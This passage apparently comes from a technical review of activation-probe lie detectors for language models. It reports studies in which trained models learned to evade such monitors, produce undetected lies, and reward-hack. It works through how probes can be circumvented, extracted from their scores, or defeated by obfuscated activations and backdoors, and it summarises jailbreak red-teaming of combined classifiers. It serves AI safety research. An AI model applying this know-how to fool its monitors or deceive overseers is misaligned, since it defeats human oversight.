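They recommend recall above 90%, off-policy training, a strong penalty for diverging from an honest reference model, and an additional monitor kept out of training. Recall depends partly on how many false alarms a developer accepts. The same detector caught about 68% of lies at a 0.1% false positive rate and 91% at 1%, so changing the threshold alone moved it from the dangerous range to the safer one. Detectors for less tidy situations rarely reach 90% recall, and even the best probes on SHADE-Arena fell well short of that at a 1% false positive rate. The recall at which models turn deceptive will differ between settings, so nobody knows how much margin a developer has in other settings.

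A developer might try to save more money by treating every flag as proof of a lie, without a human check. With 60,000 pairs, 80% recall and a 1% false positive rate, this would avoid 48,600 checks. In preliminary tests it worked about as well as the original arrangement up to 90% recall, but above that lies became more common again. Reaching such high recall means flagging many honest answers too, and penalising those gives the reward model extra information about how the detector works.

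It isn't clear how these results change with scale. Models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no consistent trend. The detector's AUROC rose from 0.981 on the smallest model to 0.995 on one with 70 billion parameters, which should help. But a larger reward model probably needs fewer examples to learn which lies the detector misses.

### Frozen readers

Cundy and Gleave measure whether the detector catches a trained model's lies by running it on the original Llama model's activations as that model processes the text. The original is a frozen reader, meaning an unchanged copy whose activations a monitor reads while another copy is trained. A frozen reader's activations depend only on the text it is given, so the trained models could lower their scores only by writing different text. The study therefore demonstrates evasion through wording, but it is not evidence that the models learned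 to change the activations behind a given lie.

The evasion was also incomplete. Many lies from the model trained at 57% recall scored below the threshold but still well above honest answers. A lower threshold would have caught them but also caused more false alarms.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) separates the two kinds of pressure mathematically. When training penalises a probe's score, one part of the gradient changes which texts the model writes, and the other changes the score the probe gives the same text. Which parts are present depends on where the probe reads activations and how its score enters training.

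| What the probe reads | How the score enters training | What can lower the score |
|---|---|---|
| A frozen copy | As a reward | Different text |
| The model in training | As a reward, without gradients through the probe | Different text, and any drift in the activations behind it |
| The model in training | With gradients through the probe | Direct changes to the activations behind a text, often along with different text |

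The last arrangement gives the training process Level 4 access. In the middle arrangement, training does not optimize the activations directly, but the same weights produce both the text and the activations, so updating the weights can still shift the activations.

Some researchers choose a frozen reader for this reason. In *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026), a model earns probe-based rewards for inventing useful training tasks. The probe reads a frozen copy, so the model can't raise its reward by shifting the activations. However, a frozen reader lacks anything the trained copy has learned since training began. If training gives the model a hidden goal, the frozen copy won't have it, and a false denial may look just like a true one. A frozen reader is therefore better suited to detecting lies that contradict the conversation than lies about how training has changed the model.

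Two studies address whether feedback can also teach a model to change its activations. *RL-Obfuscation* (Gupta and Jenner, 2025) found that reinforcement learning without gradients through the monitor could teach models to evade some internal monitors but not others. *LLMs Learn to Evade Latent Monitors from Prior Feedback Alone* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) found that models as released did not evade a monitor after seeing its earlier verdicts, but that a model fine-tuned for the purpose did. Both studies deliberately trained models for evasion, so their results show that models can learn it but don't measure how often ordinary training would produce it.

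### Training against a probe to make a model honest

A developer might also penalise a probe's score to try to remove the behaviour itself. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tests this on Qwen3-14B, using gradients through the probes and a KL penalty. The researchers updated the probes after every training step to keep up with the model's changing activations. They measured honesty with 100 prompts from MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model under pressure contradicts a belief it has stated elsewhere. The honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe and to 0.75 with several. The model kept its general abilities, and its answers remained coherent. For example, when asked to prove that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed, the trained model challenged the premise.

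Fixed probes did badly in the researchers' parallel experiments on harmful requests. The training loss went to zero, but the models still gave harmful answers because their activations had moved to the other side of the probe's boundary. A fixed probe differed from a frozen reader in these experiments because the model it read was still changing.

After the honesty training, newly trained linear probes separated honest from dishonest examples with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99 on the original model. This is good evidence that training had not erased the distinction, but weaker evidence that a new probe would catch the trained model's remaining lies, because the examples came from an existing labelled dataset. An operator would need to detect those remaining lies, and even the most honest version contradicted its stated beliefs on about a quarter of the MASK prompts.

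Fel and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire tested several ways of using internal readings in training. In one experiment, they penalised the model based on a probe's score for reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing the task as intended, and the hacking declined. When gradients flowed through the probe's score, the original probe became much less reliable, but a newly fitted linear probe could still detect reward hacking. Without those gradients, the original probe remained largely reliable.

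They also revisited the problem of harmful answers, this time with a fixed direction read on a frozen copy of the model. At the same level of usefulness, this produced less harmful models than continuously updated probes did, and it preserved monitoring better. Together, the two studies suggest that a fixed probe fails as a training signal mainly when training can change the model it reads.

Fel and colleagues describe three ways a concept can escape a probe during training. It can move to a different direction, disappear from the layer, or survive in a form no linear probe can read. They found the third in an image classifier, where a nonlinear probe still recovered the concept with an AUROC of 0.842. They call all three "circumvention" rather than the more common "obfuscation" because gradient descent does not intend to conceal anything.

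One method penalises the effect that a concept has on the model's output but leaves the model free to represent the concept. In models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, it kept preference training from increasing sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). On the 7-billion-parameter model, the original direction's AUROC fell from 0.981 to 0.931, but a newly trained linear probe still separated the cases perfectly. Nobody has yet shown that this method works for lying, where the developer wants the model to keep representing the truth and also to say it.

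The training method also seems to affect how well the monitor holds up. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) found that preference training on a probe's labels preserved the probe's accuracy better than the classifier-based methods tested. As with Cundy and Gleave's DPO models, learning from a fixed set of comparisons appears to put less pressure on the monitor. This result may not carry over to deception, because lies are often harder to spot in the text than toxic language, which is usually visible.

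A probe can also fail for reasons that have little to do with the behaviour it is meant to detect. The appendix to *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports early problems with probes that averaged over a response or used only its last token. Their scores depended heavily on response length, and responses grew longer during training. Probes with learned token weights avoided this problem.

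### Choosing between model versions

A detector can influence a model even when its verdicts aren't part of the reward. Ordinary training may put little pressure on a model to evade the detector. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* reports a "surprising lack of optimization against probes" when models learned from tasks with automatically checkable answers. But if a model triggers the detector, its developers will probably not release it, and will instead change something, train again and run the detector on the new version.

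The Alignment Forum post *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* uses an analogy to distinguish rejecting model versions that the detector flags from training on the detector. Rejecting flagged versions is like asking one stranger after another to translate a phrase into French until someone succeeds. That person probably speaks French. Training on the detector is like advertising a prize of a million pounds for the translation. People who don't speak French then have a reason to look it up, so a correct answer proves little.

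How much this helps depends on how common honest versions are. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions, four of them honest, and the monitor clears every honest version and 5% of the dishonest ones. On average 4.8 versions pass, of which 0.8 are dishonest, so a version chosen from those that pass is honest about 83% of the time, compared with 20% without the monitor. But if none of the 20 is honest, there is still a 64% chance that at least one passes and the developer releases a model whose lies the monitor doesn't catch. The post concedes this. If 1% of versions are aligned and an aligned version is only twice as likely to pass, a version that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned.

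Selection also reveals far less about the monitor than training does. A single choice among 20 versions can convey at most 4.3 bits, while verdicts on 60,000 lies at 70% recall can convey up to about 53,000 bits. The gap narrows if the developer builds each new set of versions from the last winner, which amounts to a slow form of training on the monitor. Fifty rounds of this could convey up to 216 bits, and any change that helps a version pass carries over to the next round.

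Picking the version with the lowest probe scores has a similar effect to picking the one with the fewest alarms, but scores can also distinguish between versions that raise no alarms. In either case, the chosen version's clean result is no longer independent evidence of its honesty, because the developer chose it for that result.

### Should developers train on monitors?

The strictest rule, which *Can reasoning models avoid the most forbidden technique* quotes from the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, is that developers may train on a model's final output, but never on the process that produced it or on the tools they use to inspect that process. The reason is that after such training, an absence of alarms could mean either that the bad behaviour has stopped or that the monitor can no longer detect it, and the developer can't use the monitor to tell which.

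Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, objects in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (Nanda, 2026) that all training puts pressure on an imperfect measure of what developers want. Developers accept this when they train on outputs, and Nanda sees no principled reason to treat activations differently. Some goals may also be much easier to specify using a model's internals, such as that it should not behave well only because it knows someone is watching. Nanda expects gradient descent to take the easiest route, so if honest behaviour is nearly as easy to learn as deception, even a fragile monitor might be enough to make training favour honesty.

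Cundy and Gleave's results support part of this argument. Their models became honest when undetected lies were hard to find or far from what the reference model would say, even though a perfectly disguised lie would have earned the highest reward. They became deceptive when such lies were easy to find and close to what the reference model would say. The results also show that relying on the easiest route is risky, because a developer can't know in advance which route is easiest.

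A commenter on Nanda's post defends the strict rule by arguing that developers have no obvious next thing to check if activations become unreliable. Developers who train on outputs can still examine written reasoning, and if that becomes unreliable, they can examine activations. The commenter also expects companies to adopt any useful technique until someone proves that it damages monitoring, which puts the burden of proof in the wrong place. Nanda answers that activations support many different tools, and that one may still work after training that breaks another. The newly fitted probes in the experiments above are evidence for this, but only for the amount of training used in those experiments.

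Between these positions, some writers would allow the practice under conditions. *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* argues that the main danger is repetition. Each round removes the bad behaviours that the tools catch, further training produces new ones, and after many rounds only those that no tool detects remain. A single round would do much less harm. The post proposes that a company that trains on such tools should also publish the version of the model from before this training. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* argues more generally that some measures are more useful in training and others are more useful held out, and that what a developer leaves out of training determines what it can still measure. On this view, the developer should keep at least one monitor out of training.

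Advocates of conditional use disagree about which conditions matter. Nanda worries most about regularly retraining a probe during training, because this might leave the model with no representation that a simple probe can read. In the Zurich and Tübingen experiments, the updated probes were the ones that improved behaviour, and simple probes still worked afterwards. This is some evidence against Nanda's worry, but the researchers leave open what would happen under stronger training pressure.

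Goodfire has gone furthest in treating internal readings as a normal part of training. In *Intentional design*, it aims to see what a model would learn from its data and correct it during training, instead of discovering the result afterwards. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, applied a version of this to hallucinations, false claims that a model makes without necessarily knowing they are false. Probes on the activations of Gemma 3 12B provided the rewards for the first 300 training steps for about $3,800, while verifying the claims with a strong model and web search would have cost about $344,000.

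The full system reduced hallucinations by 58%. Only ten of those percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims on its own, and the rest came from corrections it made when a monitoring probe flagged a claim. Throughout training, the reward probes read activations from a frozen copy of the model. Afterwards, they ranked corrections about equally well on the trained model's own activations, although this check used only one training run. Prasad and colleagues conclude that the intended behaviour was easier to learn than evading the probes, and they accept that further training might change this. The result is encouraging, but it provides little evidence about lying, because a model that corrects an honest mistake has no reason to hide anything, whereas Cundy and Gleave's models received more reward for lies that escaped detection.

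Critics see Goodfire's plan as a form of the forbidden technique. The LessWrong post *Goodfire and training on interpretability* says that Goodfire's approach of choosing which parts of a gradient to apply may differ from simply punishing bad thoughts, but its author doesn't know whether the difference is enough. Goodfire has a commercial interest in the answer, and its own researchers produced much of the evidence for the milder arrangements.

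An operator who buys access to a finished model usually can't see whether a monitor influenced its training or selection. A clean monitoring result deserves less trust if the developer used the monitor to choose among 50 versions or to set rewards than if the developer ran it once at the end. An operator should ask the developer which monitors influenced training or selection, how often, and whether the probes read a frozen copy or the model itself.

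## What can be guaranteed against an adversary with full access?

An adversary at Level 4 has the parameters of both the model and the monitor, so it can calculate which changes will lower the monitor's score instead of finding them by trial and error. Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024), in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, found that attacks could often cut a probe's recall on harmful answers from 100% to 0% while the model still gave most of those answers. When the model had the harder task of writing database code, evading the monitor made the code wrong more often.

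Bailey and colleagues call such activations *obfuscated* when the monitor scores them as harmless although the behaviour it is meant to detect is present. Their probes were meant to detect harmful content, so the result may not carry over exactly to lies. The drop in performance on database code suggests that hiding from a monitor can make a model worse at its task. If the same is true of lying, it probably matters more for a deception that requires long and careful work than for a false "No", which takes hardly any skill to write.

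These experiments show that particular monitors failed, but not whether a better monitor could come with a guarantee. For simple monitors, much of that question can be answered mathematically.

### The margin of a linear probe

If a lie scores m above a linear probe's threshold, the probe still flags it after any change to its activations shorter than m/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of the probe's weight vector w. No larger guarantee is possible, because any longer change in the direction opposite w pushes the score below the threshold.

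For example, suppose an activation vector has 4,096 entries and a length of 100, the probe's weight vector w has length 0.5, and a lie scores 3 above the threshold. The guarantee covers every change shorter than 6, which is 6% of the activation vector's length. A change of length 6 in a random direction would typically move the score by only about 0.05, because in 4,096 dimensions a random direction is nearly at right angles to w. In the worst case, a change of the same length lowers the score by 3, about 64 times as much, so testing a probe with random noise provides very little evidence about its safety at Level 4.

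In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) call linear classifiers trivially certifiable for this reason, but point out that a certificate shows only that a verdict is stable. If a probe scores a lie far below the threshold, the same formula guarantees that the probe will still miss that lie after any small change.

The method extends to some larger monitors by replacing ‖w‖ with the Lipschitz constant, which limits how much the score can change per unit of change in the activations. For an ordinary neural network, multiplying the layers' constants gives an upper limit on this constant. If a probe with one hidden layer has layer constants of 4 and 2, and its activation function has a constant of 1, the limit is 8. A margin of 3 then guarantees only that changes shorter than 0.375 can't flip the verdict. The true constant may be far smaller than 8, in which case the guarantee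 is much too cautious.

Brau and colleagues explain that standard attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant. The axial probe of Hollinsworth and colleagues, which has the best results on several Level 0 tests, is a small transformer, so no single constant covers it. A bound that holds only near one particular activation may still exist, but it is harder to compute, so the axial probe is one of the hardest monitors to certify.

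### From activations to text and weights

The margin bound is useful when something actually limits the change in activations, as with rounding. Two runs of the same model on the same text can produce slightly different activations, depending on the numerical format and how many requests the hardware processes together. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) measured the effect on sentiment and spam probes in three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. In a common 16-bit format, changing the number of requests moved the activations by about 1% of their length. In the example above, a change of that size could lower the score by at most 0.5, well within the margin of 3. Across all the configurations Khatri compared, 0.076% of verdicts changed when both runs read the same prompt.

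Changes in text have much larger effects. Rounding sometimes changed which token a model wrote next, and the text of the two runs then diverged. After that, activations at an early layer typically differed by about their own length, far outside a 6% bound. When probes read the twentieth generated token, 12.9% of verdicts differed between runs whose text had diverged. These texts differed only because of rounding, whereas an adversary would choose text to change the verdict.

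To turn the margin bound into a guarantee about text, an operator would have to know how far a given edit can move the activations. The monitored model is itself a transformer, so the problem with attention applies here too. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified for changes as large as those certified for convolutional networks, an older design common in image recognition.

An operator could check very small edits one by one. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about five million ways to replace one token in a 50-token answer, and testing them all would take a lot of compute but is feasible. There are about 2 × 10³¹ ways to replace five. Most of these variants would be nonsense or would no longer contain the lie, but an operator can't identify the dangerous ones without searching.

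An adversary that can change the weights has even more freedom. Later layers can compensate for changes in earlier ones, so two models can give every text the same probability while their activations at the probed layer are arbitrarily far apart. A KL penalty limits only changes in those probabilities, so it sets no fixed limit on changes in the activations. Running the probe on a separate, frozen model that reads the text removes this freedom, but the adversary can still choose the text.

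### Adding more linear probes

Dozens of linear probes together still leave most directions in activation space unmonitored. A probe's score doesn't change when the activations move at right angles to its weights. This condition is one linear equation, so k probes constrain at most k of the d directions in activation space. With 4,096-dimensional activations, 50 probes leave at least 4,046 directions, or 98.8% of the total, in which the activations can change without affecting any score. The 13 language models in *MANCE* (2026), a study of how to remove concepts from activations, have between 896 and 5,376 dimensions. Even in the smallest, 50 probes leave at least 846 directions unconstrained.

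This count doesn't prove that an adversary can hide a lie in the remaining 4,046 directions. That would be impossible if every computation that produces a lie had to move the activations along at least one of the 50 probed directions. Counting probes can't show whether the model works this way.

The adversary also only has to bring all 50 scores below their thresholds, which doesn't require avoiding the 50 directions. If the probes are at right angles to one another and defeating each one alone takes a change of length 6, the shortest change that defeats all of them has length 6√50, or about 42. That is seven times as long, but still less than half the length of the activation vector in the example. If the probes are nearly parallel, which is likely when they are trained on the same examples, a change only slightly longer than 6 may be enough.

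The scores of 4,096 independent probes would determine the activation vector completely, so the adversary could not change it in any direction without changing a score. Even this would not guarantee detection, because each verdict would still come from comparing a weighted sum with a threshold, and some patterns that are easy to recognise in the full vector are ones that a probe trained in this way can barely detect.

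### What a linear probe can't learn

The standard example is XOR, short for "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two things is true. Suppose that two entries of the activation vector, x₁ and x₂, can each be 1 or −1. They are equal when the model is honest and different when it lies. All four combinations are equally common:

- honest: (1, 1) and (−1, −1)
- lie: (1, −1) and (−1, 1)

Neither entry alone can distinguish lies from honest cases, since each is 1 half the time in both. No weighted sum with a single threshold can separate the two lies from the two honest cases. A quadratic probe can, using the score −x₁x₂, which is 1 for every lie and −1 for every honest case.

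Belrose and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that a linear predictor can do no better than a constant guess on any convex training loss if and only if the average activation is the same in every class. This explains why logistic regression fails in the XOR example. Its loss is convex and both class averages are (0, 0), so it sets the weights to zero and gives every case a probability of one half.

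If lies and honest cases have the same average activation, a linear predictor gives both averages the same score. With a convex loss, the predictor's average loss over each class is at least its loss on that class's average activation, so its overall loss can't be lower than that of always guessing that score. Conversely, if the averages differ, logistic regression can always achieve a lower loss than the best constant guess by giving a small weight to the difference between them.

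The theorem concerns the training loss, and some linear scores can still be useful. In the XOR example, a probe with weights (1, −1) and a threshold of 1 catches half the lies with no false alarms, although its AUROC is 0.5. A second probe with the opposite weights catches the other half. Logistic regression finds neither. According to *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026), a linear score can even have an AUROC other than 0.5 when the averages are equal. An operator who already knew the pattern could build a good monitor from linear parts, but standard training on labelled examples would not reveal it.

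Belrose and colleagues used the theorem to calculate the smallest change that makes the averages equal. For a concept with two classes, such as honest and deceptive, this change removes at most one direction. For 18 grammatical word classes, it removed 17 dimensions, while an earlier method removed 360. By this measure, everything linear training uses to tell lies from honest statements at a given layer could fit in one direction out of 4,096.

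Removing that direction might break the model. When Belrose and colleagues erased linearly readable information about parts of speech from every layer of LLaMA 30B, its prediction loss rose from 0.62 to 1.96 bits per byte of text. Erasing the same number of random directions left the loss at 0.62. This is good evidence that the model relied on that information, and some reason to expect that hiding information from linear probes would worsen an adversary's model. But Belrose and colleagues did not retrain the model afterwards, and they leave open whether training could get around such an erasure by encoding the concept nonlinearly. The image classifier of Fel and colleagues, described above, shows that this can happen.

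A more flexible probe may detect deception that a linear probe no longer can. *MANCE* notes that the classes can still differ in variance after linear erasure. If honest and deceptive activations are normally distributed along some direction with the same mean but standard deviations of 1 and 3, using the squared value as the score gives an AUROC of 0.80. *MANCE* therefore also removes differences in variance, then searches for remaining nonlinear traces. An adversary with the monitor's parameters could target the quadratic traces too, so switching to a quadratic probe makes hiding harder but not impossible.

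Ordinary models often convert some information into a form that a linear probe can read. According to *Compressed Computation* (2025), Marks observed in 2024 that XOR combinations of features are commonly readable along a single direction. In the small theoretical model of *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025), no linear probe can separate true from false statements before a normalisation step, but one can afterwards. An operator whose probe finds nothing at one layer should therefore try other layers. This helps with models that nobody has altered to defeat the monitor, but a Level 4 adversary can check the same layers.

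### Does using the truth mean representing it?

A more hopeful argument doesn't depend on the type of probe. If a model uses the truth to decide what to say, the activations that determine its output must carry information about the truth, so some way of reading the truth from them must exist.

The premise does not hold for every lie. An agent that answers "No" whether or not it copied a file can choose that answer without using the truth. But a model must use the truth to lie only when nobody can check, or to keep a false story consistent with a log file. The argument is therefore stronger for elaborate and selective deception than for a blanket denial.

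Where the premise holds, a decoder exists, but it may be too complicated for any practical monitor. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give a precise account of the difference. Ordinary information theory asks how much an observer with unlimited computing power could learn. Xu and colleagues first fix a family V of predictors that the observer may use, and define

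usable information = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

Here X is the activation, Y is the label "honest" or "lie", and H_V is the lowest average prediction loss that any predictor in V can achieve. The first term is this loss when the predictor is not given the activation, and the second is the loss when it is.

In the XOR example, the activation contains one full bit about whether the model is lying. The usable information is 0 bits for logistic regression and 1 bit for a family that includes quadratic predictors. Adding x₁x₂ to the activation vector would raise the usable information for logistic regression from 0 bits to 1, even though it adds no information in the ordinary sense. Encryption is the extreme case. An encrypted message may contain an opponent's complete plans, but nobody without the key can use them in any reasonable time. Belrose and colleagues mention that, in the worst case, activations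 could contain a concept only in encrypted form.

A large family V doesn't fully solve the problem, because the definition assumes that the observer finds the best predictor in the family. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) considers a trigger that behaves like a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without its secret key. A neural network can represent such a function but, under standard cryptographic assumptions, can't learn it from any feasible number of examples. A probe could fit its training data perfectly and still do no better than guessing on new inputs.

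The decoder can also differ from one model to another. Suppose that x₁ is 1 during lies and −1 during honest answers in one version of a model, and the reverse in another. Each version has a perfect decoder, but on an even mixture of the two, any fixed rule that reads only x₁ does no better than guessing. The argument from use shows that every model has a decoder, but an operator facing a Level 4 adversary needs a single decoder that works for every model the adversary might produce, which is a much stronger condition.

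Measurement doesn't remove this difficulty. Xu and colleagues show that usable information can be estimated from samples, and that the error shrinks as the sample grows if the family is not too complex. But the estimate applies to the distribution the samples came from, and an adversary that later changes the model or the text also changes that distribution.

### Limits from cryptography

Some of the strongest negative results concern backdoors, hidden behaviours that only a particular trigger activates. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that a dishonest trainer can plant backdoors that no efficient test can detect, even with the full network and its training data. The result covers two simple kinds of network built on random features. It assumes that certain lattice problems are hard for one kind, and that the planted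 clique problem is hard for the other.

This theorem does not cover transformers. It also concerns whether a network contains a backdoor, whereas a monitor has to judge one response at a time. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study a task closer to the monitor's. In their game, the attacker receives a randomly chosen trigger and alters a function so that its output changes on that trigger and on very few other inputs. The defender then sees a function and an input, and has to decide whether the input is the trigger.

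For simple enough functions, the defender can win. One example is a decision tree, which reaches its answer by asking a series of yes-or-no questions about the input. Suppose the tree has at most 1,000 endpoints, inputs are random, and the attacker may change the output on no more than one input in 2⁶⁰. To single out so few inputs, either the original tree or the altered one has to ask at least 30 questions on the trigger. The original tree asks that many questions on fewer than one in a million random inputs. The defender can therefore flag any input that takes 30 or more questions, with very few false alarms or misses. This works even if the attacker knows the rule and has complete control over the altered tree.

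This defence examines how the function reached its answer, without having to learn what a trigger looks like. Christiano and colleagues hope that similar methods will work on other kinds of function, but they prove that no efficient defence exists for the class of all circuits of practical size. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist and that programs can be efficiently scrambled so that their code reveals nothing useful. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce the construction in their proof, but they find it much more plausible that a trained network would be obfuscated in a looser sense.

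Ordinary training also limits which backdoors an attacker can install. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) examines attackers who install a backdoor only through the labels on training examples. If training on those examples teaches a model to recognise the trigger, a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training and learn to recognise it too. An attacker therefore cannot use this method to install a trigger that is too hard for the defender to learn. In tests on language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attacker could install a backdoor based on a simple secret rule, but the defender could recover the rule. When the rule was cryptographically hard, neither succeeded.

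The pseudorandom trigger described above therefore can't enter a model through labels alone, but someone who edits the weights or controls the randomness of training may still be able to plant it. Kaneko also assumes that the defender has many labelled examples of the trigger, which a real auditor rarely has. For lies, the equivalent would be a large collection of the suspect model's own statements with reliable labels, and those labels are what an operator wants the monitor to provide.

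None of this favours going back to monitoring text alone. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove under similar assumptions that for some language models, no efficient prompt filter can recognise every harmful request. They conclude that filters without access to a model's internals can't ensure safety. Their theorems don't apply to monitors that read activations, which leaves those monitors a possible advantage but not a guarantee.

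Knowing how a model was trained may help a defender more than adding another probe. Christiano and colleagues note that a defender who knew the key used to build their function could easily find its otherwise undetectable trigger. They suggest that access to the training process and data might similarly reveal a deceptive model's trigger despite obfuscation. An operator who trained the model can keep a record of both, but one who downloads weights from a stranger has no such record.

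## Do secrecy, variety and retraining restore the protection?

No guarantee is available at Level 4, so an operator can try to keep adversaries below that level by hiding parts of the monitor. The general design makes a poor secret because developers publish it. The secret would have to be something that differs between operators, such as the layer a probe reads, the examples it was trained on, or a set of spare probes that nobody has used yet. As described earlier, Carlini and colleagues allow a defender to keep a secret only if it is easy to replace after a leak and an adversary cannot extract it with queries.

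### What can serve as a key?

The layer a detector reads is easy to guess, though it is also easy to replace. Choosing one secret layer out of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B gives an attacker 6.3 bits of uncertainty, and choosing six at random raises that to 28 bits in theory. But each layer only adds to the running total it receives, so neighbouring layers contain much of the same information, and a roughly correct guess may be enough. Hiding the layer helps even less against a deployed model that tries to change its own activations. None of the models tested for activation control could direct a concept to a chosen layer, so knowing which layer is monitored would be of little use to such a model.

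Private training examples make a better key because outsiders cannot compute the resulting weights exactly. However, an adversary may need only an approximation. Suppose it trains a substitute probe on public examples, and the cosine of the angle between the substitute's weights and the secret weights is c (1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles). A change in the activations that lowers the substitute's score also lowers the secret probe's score, but it has to be 1/c times as long as it would be if the adversary knew the secret weights. In the previous section's example, a change of length 6 defeated a known probe. With a secret probe, the required length is 7.5 if c = 0.8 and 60 if c = 0.1. Secrecy adds little protection when c = 0.8 but a great deal when c = 0.1, where the change is more than half as long as the activation vector.

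An operator can estimate c by training probes on public datasets and comparing them with its own. If lying leaves one strong linear trace in the activations, good probes will tend to point along it whatever examples they were trained on, and keeping the dataset private will hide very little.

Retraining the same linear probe from a new random starting point does not create a new key either. The logistic regression loss is convex and, with the usual penalty on large weights, has a single minimum, so every starting point leads to the same probe. Neural network probes do vary. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind found high variance between starting points and used it to select better probes. That variance does not establish whether the probes also have different blind spots.

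*Neural Chameleons* (December 2025) found that evasion can carry over to monitors the adversary has never encountered, although ensembles and non-linear classifiers were harder to evade. Secrecy is therefore most useful against an adversary that has fitted its evasion to one probe.

### How long does a secret last?

A probe's weights become less secret each time an outsider learns a score. A linear probe on Llama 3.3 70B has 8,192 weights and one constant. Anyone can download this model and compute its activations, so each exact score gives an outsider one linear equation in those 8,193 unknowns. With 8,193 linearly independent equations, the outsider can solve for the probe. A probe that returns exact scores therefore fails the second of Carlini and colleagues' conditions.

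Verdicts leak much less information. Stored coarsely, at four bits each, the weights take up about 33,000 bits. If the monitor flags 1% of cases, each verdict carries about 0.08 bits, so an adversary would need at least 400,000 verdicts to collect that much. This figure is optimistic for the operator, because an adversary that can choose borderline cases may learn up to one bit per verdict, and it may need only a rough estimate of the direction.

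A held-out monitor, whose scores nobody uses to train models or choose between them, leaks no information as long as nobody acts on it. But if the developer retrains the model in response to an alarm and tests it again with the same monitor, that monitor is no longer held out. To avoid this, the developer can keep several held-out monitors and retire each one once it has influenced a decision.

Running many probes takes little computing power. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a linear probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small, separate text classifier. A hundred such probes would need less than half a percent of that classifier's computation. New training examples are harder to get. A hundred probes trained on the same examples are likely to fail together,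 so a developer gains little by retiring one and switching to the next.

### Do two monitors miss the same lies?

Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of lies, and the operator acts if either one raises an alarm. If their errors are independent, only 1% of lies get past both. If they always miss the same lies, the second monitor adds nothing and the figure stays at 10%. In general, the share that both miss is

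p² + r·p(1 − p)

where p is the miss rate of each monitor and r is the correlation between their misses. A correlation of 0.5 gives 5.5%, halfway between the two cases. Even a correlation of 0.1 nearly doubles the 1% to 1.9%.

The second monitor also adds false alarms. Two independent monitors that each flag 1% of honest cases together flag about 2%. An operator who can't handle more reviews has to raise both thresholds, and each monitor then misses more lies.

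A joint miss rate of 1% applies to lies drawn at random, but an adversary looks for the lies that both monitors miss. In the earlier example of a model that reports on its own programming work, undetected lies started at 1% of all reports and outnumbered the honest ones after eight rounds of training. If a second monitor had cut their initial share to 0.1%, this would have taken twelve rounds. Variety gives lasting protection against this kind of training only if the lies that both monitors miss are so rare, or so far from what the model would normally write, that the model never produces them during training.

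Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic provide some evidence that a probe and a text monitor miss different cases. They studied jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give help it should refuse, in this case with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They trained a linear probe on activations from all layers of Claude Sonnet 4 and compared it with two text classifiers, one about a third the size of the other. They tested the monitors on about 7,000 exchanges in which human testers had tried to obtain such help, and set each monitor's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of ordinary conversations.

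The probe's scores correlated less with the larger text classifier's than the smaller classifier's did, even though all three monitors had learned from the same kind of data. Averaging the probe's scores with the larger classifier's let through fewer attacks than either monitor alone, and fewer than averaging the two classifiers' scores. The researchers chose the weights for each average on the test set, which can exaggerate the benefit, but weighting the probe and the larger classifier equally did nearly as well.

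This comparison used a fixed set of attacks written by testers who were not trying to get past this probe, so for the probe the test is close to Level 0. The correlation between scores is also only an indirect measure of whether two monitors miss the same attacks. The result is still a good reason to pair a probe with a text monitor before adding a second text monitor.

### What happened when people attacked the combination

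Cunningham and colleagues also paid testers to attack four complete systems. The testers could see whether an attempt succeeded, which puts them at Level 3. A "high-risk vulnerability" is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. The table shows how much computation each system uses relative to the oldest one.

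| System | Queries by testers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate text classifiers for input and output | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 100 |
| One text classifier that reads the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 150 |
| Two such classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 28 |
| A probe, followed by a text classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 3.5 |

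The system with the probe had the lowest rate, but a single vulnerability is too few to establish a ranking. If it had been no better than the oldest system, testers would have found 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 queries, and one or none about 12% of the time. The systems also protected different Claude models, and the questions and payments changed over the course of testing. The saving in compute is much clearer than the gain in robustness. The testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the last system without finding an attack that answered all eight questions at that level of detail. They hadn't found one for the third system either, but expert testers outside the programme later did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

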